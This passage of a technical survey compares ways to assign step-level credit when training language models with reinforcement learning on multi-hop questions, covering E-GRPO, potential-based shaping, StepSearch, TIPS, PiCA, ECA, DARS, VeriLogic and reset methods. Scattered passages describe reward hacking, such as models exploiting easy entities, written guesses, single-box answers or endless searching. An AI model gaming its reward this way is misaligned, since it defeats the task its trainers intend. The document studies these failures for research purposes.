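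### Once an early hop is wrong

E-GRPO compares every entity with the gold chain. A trainer could instead judge each hop by whether it follows from the entity the model found. The two rules would score the rollout that starts with Matt Damon differently.

| Hop | Model's result | Compared with the gold chain | Given the model's previous entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor who won the Oscar | Matt Damon | Wrong | Wrong |
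| 1997 film starring that actor | *Good Will Hunting* | Wrong | Right |
| Director of that film | Gus Van Sant | Wrong | Right |

Damon did star in *Good Will Hunting* in 1997, and Van Sant did direct it, so this rollout gets two of three hops right under the second rule, which I will call conditional scoring.

Conditional scoring also gives the near-miss two, since Luhrmann did direct *Romeo + Juliet*. Against the gold chain, the near-miss gets one hop right and the Damon rollout gets none. E-GRPO was designed to capture this difference between the two failures, and conditional scoring removes it.

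*THOR* (2026) describes the same pattern with the question "Which university did the author of *The Hobbit* attend?" If a model confuses the author with someone connected to the films, its later hops fit that person and lead to the wrong university.

The case for conditional scoring is that the model did the later lookups correctly, and penalising those steps individually might make it worse at finding a film's director. Conditional scoring can also accept a valid route that isn't in the gold chain.

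On the other hand, a correct lookup from the wrong actor usually brings the model no closer to the answer, so it has little or no causal credit. A model could even gain reward by choosing a wrong entity whose facts are easy to find. Conditional scoring is also harder, because the grader must check facts about any entity the model might name, while gold-chain scoring needs only a stored list.

Researchers who label errors in mathematical reasoning face the same choice. If a solver calculates x = 2 instead of 3, its later algebra can be valid and still give the wrong result. *ProcessBench* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by labelling only the earliest error, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after it. A trainer who did this with the Damon rollout would penalise the first hop and leave the others unscored, but would miss any later recovery.

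*Beyond the First Error* (2025) keeps the steps after the first error, labelling a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. A model that returned from Damon to DiCaprio would then get credit for doing so. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) instead gives valid steps that rest on a false premise a separate label, "accumulation error". With that label, a trainer could penalise the step that named the wrong actor but not the lookups that followed.

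Zhang and colleagues use conditional scoring in their search method. A language model splits the question into single-hop statements with blanks for the hidden entities. A judge fills the blanks with the entities in the model's final response, even if these differ from the gold entities, and checks each statement against the web pages that the response cites. A supported statement counts only if other supported statements connect it to the final answer. Without this connection check, the four-billion-parameter model learned to find entities that satisfied isolated statements, and its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 15.1.

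The connection check alone would not catch the Damon rollout, because the two true statements about *Good Will Hunting* lead directly to Van Sant. The other safeguard, known as gating, adds the step reward only to rollouts with the correct final answer, so this one earns nothing. The drawback is that a group with no correct answers again gives no signal.

How often an early error causes a later one depends on the task. *Omanic* tests this by giving models either the correct earlier answers or their own. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the error rate on the fourth hop was 33.0% with their own answers and 28.3% with the correct ones, so earlier errors did not cause most of the errors at that hop. However, each sub-question in the benchmark has four answer options, and a model that has to search without options may find it harder to recover from an early error.

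### Rewarding both ends of a relation

Entity rewards also work on images, where the reference is a location instead of a name. *Think and Answer ME* (Lyu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to find things in aerial photographs from written descriptions. For "the car to the left of the warehouse", the model must draw a box around the car (the subject) and another around the warehouse (the object). A photograph may show dozens of cars, so the model needs the warehouse to pick out the right one, much as a later hop needs a bridge entity.

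Each box earns a base score r for its overlap with the reference box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The score is 1 for an overlap above 0.75, 0.8 above 0.5, 0.4 above 0.25 and otherwise 0. The entity reward is a weighted average:

entity reward = (1/N) × sum of wᵢ × rᵢ

Here N is the number of boxes the model draws, and the weight w is 1.5 for the subject and 1.25 for each object. For the relation as a whole, the model earns a bonus of 0.3 if it matches the subject and at least one object, and another 0.3 if it matches two or more objects. An overlap above 0.25 counts as a match. Correct formatting adds at most 0.6.

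The bonus is small but changes which answer earns the most reward. Without it, two perfect boxes, one for the car and one for the warehouse, earn an average of 1.375. A perfect box for the car alone earns 1.5, because N counts only the boxes the model drew, so the model would do better to leave the warehouse out. With the bonus, the complete answer earns 1.675 and the car alone still earns 1.5.

The ablations fit this arithmetic. When Lyu and colleagues removed the bonus, models tended to draw only one object even when the description mentioned more. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average accuracy fell from 40.4% to 33.3%, with a larger drop for objects (42.1% to 33.2%) than for subjects (38.6% to 33.5%). Qwen3-VL-4B's fell from 37.7% to 33.0%, below the 36.1% it had reached before reinforcement learning. Removing the reward for putting the reasoning and answer in separate, marked sections lowered the two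 models' accuracy by 3.6 and 2.5 points, respectively.

The full reward improved all ten models that Lyu and colleagues tested by 1.5 to 13.4 points over their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning used 2,149 examples and reinforcement learning used 10,305, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a version with a plain outcome reward to show how much the separate entity scores contribute. The credit is also still partial, because a well-placed subject box gets the same advantage as a badly placed object box beside it.

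### Judging the reasoning as a whole

Some trainers do without gold entities and have another language model judge the reasoning. In *KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026), a model with seven billion parameters looks up entities in a knowledge graph as it reasons. A 70-billion-parameter model then reads the full reasoning and gives it a single score between 0 and 1. The total reward has four parts:

reward = min(0.5 × number of lookups, 0.8) + 0.5 for correct format + reasoning score + 1 for a correct answer

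The judge can accept routes that no gold chain contains, including ones that backtrack, and answers from memory when the graph lacks a fact. But its score doesn't identify the hop that failed. E-GRPO also gives each rollout a single score, though its program identifies the missing entities.

The final answer contributes less than a third of the maximum reward of about 3.3, so a rollout with a wrong answer can earn more than one with a right answer. For example, a well-formatted rollout with two lookups, a reasoning score of 0.9 and a wrong answer gets 2.2. A rollout with the right answer, no lookups and a reasoning score of 0.3 gets 1.3, with no format reward because that also requires a search.

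Wang and Yu removed each part of the reward in turn and tested the model on eight benchmarks. Removing the answer reward lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the reasoning reward, and lowered it more on every benchmark. This contradicts their claim that the reasoning reward matters most. Removing the lookup or format reward lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average.

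The reasoning score seems to help, though not only on chains. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on ComplexWebQuestions, which requires several hops, and by 2.9 points on Zero-Shot RE, where the model fills in one missing part of a fact. On ComplexWebQuestions, the choice of training questions mattered about as much. Wang and Yu drop one-hop questions after an initial phase of training, and keeping them lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

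## How can credit go only to the step that earned it?

To give local credit instead of one score per rollout, a trainer divides the rollout into steps, scores each step, and applies the result only to the tokens the model wrote in that step. Most methods also keep the outcome reward, so that

advantage of a token = outcome advantage + β × advantage of the step that contains it

where β sets the weight of the step score. The near-miss had an outcome advantage of −0.71. With β at 1 and step advantages of +0.5 for DiCaprio and −0.5 for *Romeo + Juliet*, the two steps would get −0.21 and −1.21.

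A reasoning chain is easy to divide into steps when the model uses a search tool. Each step is usually a query and the reasoning that led to it, and the final answer is a separate step. Trainers leave the returned passages out of the update because the model didn't write them. If the model only reasons in text, the trainer has to either ask the model for marked sections or split the text by some rule.

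The score can also reflect what happened after the step. A search for the Oscar winner may find nothing about James Cameron, but the later search that does find him depends on the first. Many trainers therefore add up all the rewards from a step to the end of the rollout, a sum called the *return*. Some also multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, so distant rewards count for less.

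### Step rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Extra rewards can change which behaviour scores highest. In early experiments recounted by Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, systems found it profitable to revisit the same place many times, because each visit paid and leaving cost nothing. The standard remedy is *potential-based shaping*, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and pays each step for the change:

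step reward = γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before it)

For a language model, the state is the question and all the text so far. With no discounting (γ = 1), the step rewards of a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_N add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes to the first and last potentials, because every potential between them is added once and subtracted once. Φ(s₀) is the same for every rollout of a question, but Φ(s_N) depends on where the rollout ended, so it can favour one rollout over another. Grześ shows that setting the final state's potential to zero removes this problem.

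The same cancellation works from any point in the rollout. If the final potential is zero, the return from a step is

return = outcome reward − Φ(state before the step)

The subtracted amount is the same for every step the model could take from a given state, so the step that was better under the outcome reward is still better, and the optimal policies stay the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the task.

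In the near-miss, only the first hop of a three-hop rollout succeeds. The final answer is wrong, so the outcome reward is 0. Let the potential be the fraction of hops the model has resolved.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Step reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names DiCaprio | 0 | 1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Picks *Romeo + Juliet* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Answers Baz Luhrmann | 1/3 | 0 (reset) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

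The last step's reward subtracts the 1/3 that the first step received, so the correct first hop has a return of 0, the same as under the outcome reward alone. The rollout that starts with Matt Damon resolves no hops, so its returns are all 0 and the two first steps have equal returns. Shaping can separate them only if the trainer sums observed rewards over fewer steps, for example by adding the first step's own reward of +1/3 to an estimate of the return that usually follows.

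Rewards for later steps can be compared fairly only when the steps start from the same state. The near-miss gets −1/3 for its second step and the Damon rollout gets 0, but choosing *Good Will Hunting* was no better than choosing *Romeo + Juliet*. The near-miss scored lower because its second step started from a different state, one worth 1/3, and lost that value. Once the model has found DiCaprio, going on to *Titanic* and James Cameron returns 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, compared with −1/3 for the near-miss. The gap is 1, the same as without shaping.

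*EG-GRPO* (2026) makes this kind of comparison during training. It lists the pieces of evidence a question needs and rewards a step for each piece that appears for the first time. It compares each step with others the model took when it had already found the same pieces, and accepts looser matches when too few steps match exactly.

Without the reset, the near-miss keeps its final potential of 1/3, so its step rewards and its returns are both +1/3, 0 and 0. DiCaprio then earns a higher return than Matt Damon even in a group where every rollout fails, which is what a trainer wants on long chains.

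But the goal has changed, because each rollout's total reward is now the outcome reward plus the fraction of hops it resolved. Suppose one policy always finds the actor and the film but names the right director only 30% of the time. Another skips both and answers correctly from memory half the time. The first policy earns an average reward of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 1.07 and the second earns 0.5 × 4/3 ≈ 0.67, so training favours the less accurate policy. A trainer who cares about the evidence as well as the answer may prefer this result, but can no longer rely on the guarantee.

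Grześ gives a more extreme example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without the reset, the ending with no reward looks better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

A language model's state includes all the text so far, so the running total of almost any step rewards is a potential. Without discounting, a method therefore keeps the original goal if it subtracts that total at the last step. Most of the methods below don't do this.

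### Four ways to score a search

StepSearch measures whether a search brought back documents that the question needs. It takes these gold documents from MuSiQue, and its reward for one round of searching is

step reward = information gain − redundancy

The information gain is the average increase, across the gold documents, in the best match so far for each one. The match depends on shared words, with rare words counting for more. Redundancy is the share of returned documents that the model has already seen. If a question has three gold documents and a search raises the best match for only one of them, from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 0.6/3 = 0.2. If one of the three returned documents is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33, so the search earns 0.2 − 0.33 = −0.13 even though it found something useful.

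StepSearch raised average accuracy on four multi-hop benchmarks from 17.9% to 29.4% with a three-billion-parameter model and from 32.2% to 36.2% with a seven-billion-parameter model. The outcome-only baseline was PPO with a reward for the words that the final answer shares with the reference. StepSearch also rewards the whole rollout for using reference search terms, but this reward did little for the smaller model. Adding only this reward to PPO gave 19.9%, while adding only the step rewards gave 30.0%.

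Most datasets have no gold documents for each hop. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, need only the final answer. They ask how much more likely a teacher is to give that answer after each search, where the teacher is a frozen copy of the model in training that they refresh from time to time:

Φ = log(teacher's probability of giving any accepted answer, given the text so far)

step reward = α × (Φ after the search − Φ before it)

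A search that raises the probability of "James Cameron" from 5% to 20% earns α × log 4, or about 1.39α. Xie and colleagues set the final potential to zero in their derivation, so the guarantee holds. By the same derivation, the return from a search is the outcome reward minus α times the potential before the search, so what the search finds changes its return only if it affects the final answer. The benefit probably comes from PPO's second network, which predicts returns, a task that may be easier once the potential accounts for part of them.

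Compared with outcome-only PPO, TIPS raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 30.2% to 33.6% with a three-billion-parameter model and from 37.3% to 41.7% with a seven-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, the gain was 7.0 points on the four multi-hop benchmarks and only 1.0 on the three single-hop ones. PPO's accuracy on multi-hop questions had drifted down during training, and TIPS may mainly have prevented that decline, so the larger multi-hop gain may be weaker evidence of better chaining than it looks. The larger gain on multi-hop benchmarks also depends on the baseline. With the smaller model, TIPS beat GRPO by 1.0 point on multi-hop benchmarks and 5.0 on single-hop ones, and the two methods had the same score on MuSiQue.

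The guarantee covers which policy is best, but it doesn't ensure that training will produce that policy. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with a different model as teacher, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 29% or 30%, well below plain PPO. The size of the step rewards also mattered, with Qwen3-4B scoring 7.3% higher than PPO in relative terms when the rewards were moderate and 3.4% lower when they were large.

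A third approach is to estimate the chance of success directly. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, train a separate three-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 rollouts for MuSiQue questions. It estimates f, the probability that the final answer will be right given the steps so far, and a step earns

step reward = log f(after the step) − log f(before it)

If finding DiCaprio raises f from 0.2 to 0.4, that step earns log 2, or about +0.69. If choosing *Romeo + Juliet* then lowers it to 0.1, that step earns about −1.39.

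PiCA doesn't reset the final potential to zero. It sets f to 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, and the potential is the logarithm of f, so a successful rollout still ends with zero potential. After a wrong answer the potential would be minus infinity, which training can't use, and in practice PiCA's step rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the estimate of f were perfect and the potential had a finite floor, wrong answers would be penalised a second time, but the best policy under a right-or-wrong reward would not change.

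However, PiCA departs from this ideal in two ways. Its training raises f at steps that produce a reference sub-question or sub-answer, whether or not they made success more likely. It also applies a growing penalty for each search from the third onward. With only this penalty and the answer reward, the model learned to write less and less, and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps. Adding the step reward prevented this.

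PiCA scored 39.6% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 42.6% with the 7-billion one, on the same seven benchmarks as TIPS. In relative terms, these scores are 15.1% and 12.1% higher than those of outcome-only PPO, or about 5 points each.

Both TIPS and PiCA score everything the model has written, including its thoughts. A model could therefore raise its score by writing down a guess, without finding any evidence for it. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* closes this loophole with a method called ECA, which shows the scorer only the question and the documents retrieved so far:

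Φ = average log-probability per token of the reference answer, given the question and documents

return from a search = (Φ with all documents at the end − Φ with the documents before the search) / 6

The 6 is a scaling constant, the limit of three searches multiplied by two. In an example from the paper, the potential starts at −8 and becomes −4 after the first search and −7 after the second and third. The first search gets +1/6 because the rollout ended with better evidence than it started with. The second gets −1/2 because it brought back misleading documents, and the third gets 0. A variant that limits the size of each change to 2 before adding them up gives the first search 0, and it was slightly less accurate overall.

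ECA then compares each return with those in the other half of the group. Within a single group, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the size of a lone success, much as it cancels α in E-GRPO. A search that finds nothing new can lose credit but not gain it. This rule may explain why the smaller model repeated a query in 25% of its rollouts, compared with 42% after plain GRPO.

Because ECA doesn't reset the final potential, a useful search can earn credit in a rollout that fails. With a three-billion-parameter model, ECA produced a signal in 97.8% of groups where every answer was wrong. In other groups it makes only a small correction, since the step term is at most 0.2 in either direction. The near-miss has an outcome advantage of −0.58 under ECA, so even an excellent search in that rollout would get −0.38.

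ECA beat GRPO by 1.03 points at three billion parameters and 4.80 at seven billion. The smaller model gained 2.2 points on single-hop benchmarks and 0.2 on multi-hop ones, while the larger model gained 5.2 and 4.5. Neither result suggests that ECA helps with chaining in particular, because both models gained less on multi-hop benchmarks. GRPO was also a weak baseline for the larger model. RLOO, another outcome-only method, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, scored 40.6%, 2.1 points below ECA.

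One weakness of ECA for reasoning chains is that a document can reveal a bridge entity without making the final answer more likely. For example, a page about the 2016 Oscars may name DiCaprio but not James Cameron. Because ECA counts later improvements, the search that found DiCaprio can share the credit once the model finds *Titanic*. But in the near-miss, the model never finds *Titanic*, so its one correct hop may receive no credit.

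The table gives each method's accuracy after that of its outcome-only baseline. PiCA's baselines are calculated from its relative gains.

| Method | What it measures | Baseline | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch (four benchmarks) | New gold documents, minus repeats | PPO | 17.9 → 29.4 | 32.2 → 36.2 |
| TIPS | Teacher's likelihood of the answer | PPO | 30.2 → 33.6 | 37.3 → 41.7 |
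| PiCA | Estimated chance of success | PPO | 34.4 → 39.6 | 38.0 → 42.6 |
| ECA | Likelihood of the answer from documents alone | GRPO | 37.2 → 38.2 | 37.8 → 42.6 |

Each method beat its own baseline, but the table can't show which measure is best. Xie and colleagues report 28.5% for GRPO with the seven-billion-parameter model, while the ECA paper reports 37.8% for GRPO with the same model and benchmarks. That nine-point difference is larger than any of the gains at this model size.

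### When one error undermines later steps

None of these four methods records which steps depend on which. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a graph of the conditions a solution must meet, with arrows from each condition to those that rely on it. Their method is called DARS. A language model reads each finished rollout and marks the conditions that each step verified, broke or repaired. A fixed formula then turns the marks into a potential:

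Φ = (sum of the weights of all verified conditions) / (number of conditions)

weight = e^(−λd)

Here d is the number of arrows to a condition from its nearest broken ancestor, an earlier condition that it relies on and that the model got wrong. A condition with no broken ancestor has a weight of 1. Each step earns the change in Φ, up to a limit of 0.3 in most runs. If the model repairs the broken condition, the conditions that rely on it get their weight back, provided they are still correct.

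This is a compromise between gold-chain scoring and conditional scoring. Suppose the annotating model accepts the film and the director in the Damon rollout as valid lookups in themselves. With λ at 1, DARS gives the film a weight of 0.37 and the director 0.14. Setting λ to 0 would make DARS the same as conditional scoring, and a very large λ would reduce both weights to almost zero.

Chen and colleagues compared settings of λ on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

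| λ | Credit for steps that rely on an error | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | 90.2 |
| 0.5 | Moderately reduced | 94.3 |
| 1 | Strongly reduced | 91.4 |
| Infinite | None | 84.2 |

Ignoring dependent steps altogether was the worst choice, at least in tasks where the model can often go back and repair its mistake.

The shape of the graph matters when a question branches, like the MuSiQue one about Germans in a former colony. If the model establishes all four facts and then wrongly changes the continent, DARS doesn't change Portugal's weight, because Portugal doesn't depend on the continent. If a trainer treated the facts as a single chain, Portugal would lose most of its weight just because it came second.

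| Fact | Weight in the graph | Weight in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| South America (now broken) | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal | 1 | 0.37 |
| Brazil | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Number of Germans | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Potential | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Chen and colleagues tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must buy a product that meets several requirements. Some requirements depend on others. For example, getting the right scent depends on choosing the right type of product, but the price requirement is independent. When they flattened the graph into a chain that followed the order of the rollout, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%, and the average score for requirements met fell from 79.5 to 61.1.

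WebShop has many independent requirements, so the effect is probably largest there. For an unbranched question like the *Revenant* one, the graph is already a chain, so flattening it changes nothing. Results from a simpler rule, which credits only the steps before the first error, fit this explanation. The rule helped on ALFWorld, where the goals are chains, but hurt on WebShop and on search questions.

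On search questions, Chen and colleagues compared DARS with GiGPO, which uses only the outcome reward but compares steps taken from the same state. With a seven-billion-parameter model, DARS raised accuracy on held-out questions from 39.5% to 41.6%. With the graph reward alone, the model eventually searched repeatedly without answering, and DARS beat GiGPO only after Chen and colleagues added rewards for committing to an answer. DARS doesn't subtract its potential at the end, so a model can keep the reward for progress that never leads to an answer. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their reward preserves the optimal policy.

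### Same scores, different tokens

Most of these comparisons change two things at once. The step scores contain information that the baseline lacks, and the trainer applies each score to its own step. To test whether applying scores this way matters, an experiment has to keep the same scores and change only which tokens receive them.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of DARS on mathematics problems without tools. Both used the same graphs and marks, but one combined them into a single score for the whole response, while the other gave local credit. Local credit raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.2% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 79.5%, a difference too small to be conclusive. The models scored 57.5% and 79.2% before training, so training with the single score did not improve either model's accuracy.

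In *VeriLogic*, a different team (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a more thorough test on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. The model writes a separate section, or path, for each possibility. The first contains a formal proof of the statement and the second a formal proof of its opposite, and the program Lean checks both proofs. The third explains why the facts might not settle the matter, so it has no proof to check.

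Each path earns its own reward for reaching the right conclusion, for a valid proof if it needs one, and for agreeing with the rest of the response. VeriLogic compares this reward only with those for the same path in other rollouts. A token mask, which is 1 inside a path and 0 elsewhere, then applies the result to that path:

advantage of a token = outcome advantage + β × sum over the paths of (mask × path advantage)

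The outcome part also rewards correct formatting. Using an eight-billion-parameter model, VeriLogic applied the path advantages in different places while keeping the rewards and training budget the same.

| Tokens that received each path's advantage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 92.7 |
| Its own path | 93.7 |
| The whole response | 90.8 |
| A random stretch of the same length | 86.9 |
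| The opposite path (true and false swapped) | 72.8 |

The path scores helped when each was applied only to its own path, but spreading the same scores over the whole response was worse than not using them. This is the clearest evidence that local credit can work where partial credit fails.

Placing credit correctly added only one point to plain GRPO, and the complete system's 96.5% also depends on repairing failed proofs after training. Small differences on this test should be interpreted cautiously, because a control run with random rewards raised the model's score from 90.0% before reinforcement learning to 91.9%. The paths are also easier to separate than hops, because no path depends on the result of another.

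With hops, it is less obvious where a step begins. ECA normally applies a search's credit to both the query and the reasoning before it. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way with ECA's step-limited variant reached 38.1% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for plain GRPO. Crediting the query alone lowered accuracy to 35.3%, although 98% of the groups with no right answer still produced a signal. According to the ECA paper, this is because the model decides what to look up while reasoning, so crediting only the query misses that decision. Applying the first search's credit to the whole rollout gave 36.4%, also below GRPO, though that version lacked the rule against repeated searches.

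## Can step credit be worked out from final answers alone?

Most of the step scores described so far come from a gold chain, a judge or another model's estimate of success. Gold chains are scarce for long questions, and judges and estimates can be wrong. A trainer could instead rely on final answers, which are easy to check, and run extra rollouts to see which steps mattered.

### The case against step rewards

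In an early comparison on grade-school mathematics, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave models feedback either on the final answer or on the reasoning steps (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). Feedback on answers alone was enough for a low rate of wrong answers, and it needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped achieve a low rate of faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore recommended feedback on answers when a reliable and complete check of the answer exists, and feedback on steps otherwise.

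In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of model-written solutions and trained a verifier on the labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8%. But the verifier assessed finished candidate solutions, so the result doesn't show that step labels also make a better reward for training the model that writes the solutions.

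The best-known argument against step rewards comes from DeepSeek. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how its model R1-Zero learned to reason from rule-based rewards for correct answers and formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added supervised training for the full model, R1. R1 performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, on reasoning tasks.

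DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and dropped them, for reasons listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. They also concluded that a trained step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model learns to score well instead of solving the problem, and that the scorer would need its own retraining pipeline.

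Outcome rewards have since been used to train models to reason over several rounds. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop periodically, summarise its progress and continue from the summary alone. A bad early summary can ruin all the later rounds, much as a wrong first hop ruins a chain. Yan and colleagues gave every round in a rollout the same advantage, based on whether the final answer was right and how few rounds it took. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose by 21% and was 9% higher than with reinforcement learning on ordinary long reasoning. Some of the 21% gain may come from the supervised fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning.

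These results show that an outcome reward can be enough when the model sometimes solves the problem, but they don't measure what step credit would have added.

DeepSeek's objections are also weaker for multi-hop questions than for general reasoning, because each search is a natural step and a program can check it against a stored entity name without a trained scorer. The objections still apply when no gold chain exists and a judge has to decide whether a step is good. Researchers have developed methods for such cases that work out step credit from final answers.

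### What a collection of final scores contains

A trainer who sees only final scores may still be able to work out useful step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove this for a fixed collection of rollouts, under one condition. In their setting, the total reward of a rollout is the sum of its step rewards, but the trainer sees only the total. The trainer fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. The trainer can then use these fitted rewards in any algorithm that requires step rewards.

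The obvious danger is that the function gives one step too much and another too little. The totals would still match, but a policy that took only the first of these steps would look better than it is. The theorem limits this error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error in a policy's estimated reward ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, M the number of candidate reward functions and n the number of rollouts. C measures how well the collection covers the policy that the trainer wants to evaluate:

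C = largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of (how often the new policy takes that action in that state / how often the old policy did)

The old policy is the one that produced the rollouts. If the new policy takes an action that the old policy never took, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If C is moderate, training on total rewards alone takes more rollouts than training on step rewards, but the extra factor grows only as a power of H.

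The proof relies on many rollouts passing through the same state. They arrive and leave by different routes, and the fitted rewards have to match the total for every combination. This is possible only if the error before that state is nearly the same on every route and the error after it is nearly the opposite. The errors then also cancel for the new policy, provided it stays in well-covered states, though the individual step rewards can still be wrong.

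Earlier analyses compared how often the two policies produce a whole rollout, and that ratio can be far larger than C. Suppose a rollout consists of ten unrelated lookups, the old policy gets each right with probability 0.6, and the new policy gets them all right. The ratio for each lookup is 1/0.6, so C is about 1.7. The ratio for the whole rollout is 1/0.6¹⁰, or about 165.

A dependency chain doesn't have this advantage. The tenth hop starts from the right entity only if the first nine hops were right, so the old policy completes it from there in just 0.6% of rollouts. C is then 165 as well, and it grows exponentially with the number of hops. A language model's state also includes all the text so far, so two rollouts that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that covering states then amounts to covering whole rollouts. A trainer might get around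 this by treating rollouts that have found the same entities as in the same state.

The theorem's comparison is also narrower than one between outcome rewards and per-hop labels. Its step rewards are parts of the total reward that the trainer wants to maximise. If only the final answer counts, they are 0 at every hop before the last, so seeing them would add nothing. A gold chain adds information about which intermediate results lead to the answer, and the theorem doesn't cover how much that information helps.

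It also gives no method for collecting rollouts that cover a good policy. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to explore for itself. The paper gives an algorithm that can learn from totals alone, with a number of rollouts proportional to H³ and to a related measure of coverage. However, it also constructs a two-step problem where learning from totals takes a number of rollouts exponential in d, the number of features that determine the reward, compared with roughly d² if the learner sees step rewards. The difficulty in that problem comes from the form of the reward, not the length of the chain.

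Jia and colleagues also prove a result closer to practice. Suppose a trainer rewards each step by its advantage under some fixed policy, which is how much the step raises that policy's average final reward. The best policy under these step rewards is then also the best under the final reward, for the same reason as with potential-based shaping. This isn't true if the trainer rewards each step by the average final reward expected after it, rather than by the change in that average. For a right-or-wrong answer, the advantage is the change in the fixed policy's chance of success, which a trainer can measure by running that policy from just before and just after the step.

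### Going back to an earlier step

To measure that change, a trainer returns to an intermediate state, which is called a *reset*. For a model that only writes text, this means keeping the text up to some point and deleting the rest. The model then writes several new continuations, and the share that end in the right answer estimates the chance of success from that state. The credit for a step is the estimated chance after it minus the estimated chance before it.

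With invented numbers, the near-miss on the *Revenant* question might look like this:

| Text that the trainer keeps | Successful continuations out of 8 | Credit for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 2 | |
| Up to DiCaprio | 4 | +0.25 |
| Up to *Romeo + Juliet* | 0 | −0.50 |

The correct hop now gets positive credit and the wrong one negative credit, even though the rollout failed and the trainer has no gold chain. But the estimates are noisy. With eight continuations on each side, the standard error of the +0.25 is about 0.23, and halving that error takes four times as many continuations.

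Doing this for every step of a long rollout takes a lot of compute. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical during training when the steps are small and the reasoning is long. Instead of generating new continuations, they measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer and to a reference solution after each segment of a rollout, and credit the segment with the change in both. But a reference solution amounts to a gold chain, and the estimate can be wrong if the model is following a different valid route.

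### Random and self-located resets

Resetting at only one point takes less compute. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) take a failed rollout, return to one step and sample four continuations. They compare the continuations with one another using GRPO's formula and apply each advantage only to the newly written text. Any differences in the results must come from that text, because all four continuations share the same opening. The rest of the training data consists of four ordinary rollouts from the start of the question.

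They tested two ways of choosing the step. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks one at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) tells the model that its answer was wrong, asks for the number of the first faulty step, and resets to just before that step. In the near-miss, a model that located its error correctly would keep DiCaprio and look for the film again.

Samanta and colleagues also analyse an idealised version to show why the choice of where to reset matters. If the model could do noticeably better at only a tenth of the states it reaches, random resets would dilute the useful signal tenfold. The number of samples needed grows with the square of that dilution, so a locator that always found those states would need about a hundredth as many samples.

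The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The researchers describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO. The table gives accuracy on four of the benchmarks, including StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several reasoning steps that the question doesn't state.

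| Benchmark | Model | GRPO (%) | RRPO (%) | SRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 14B | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| StrategyQA | 7B | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 14B | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7B | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
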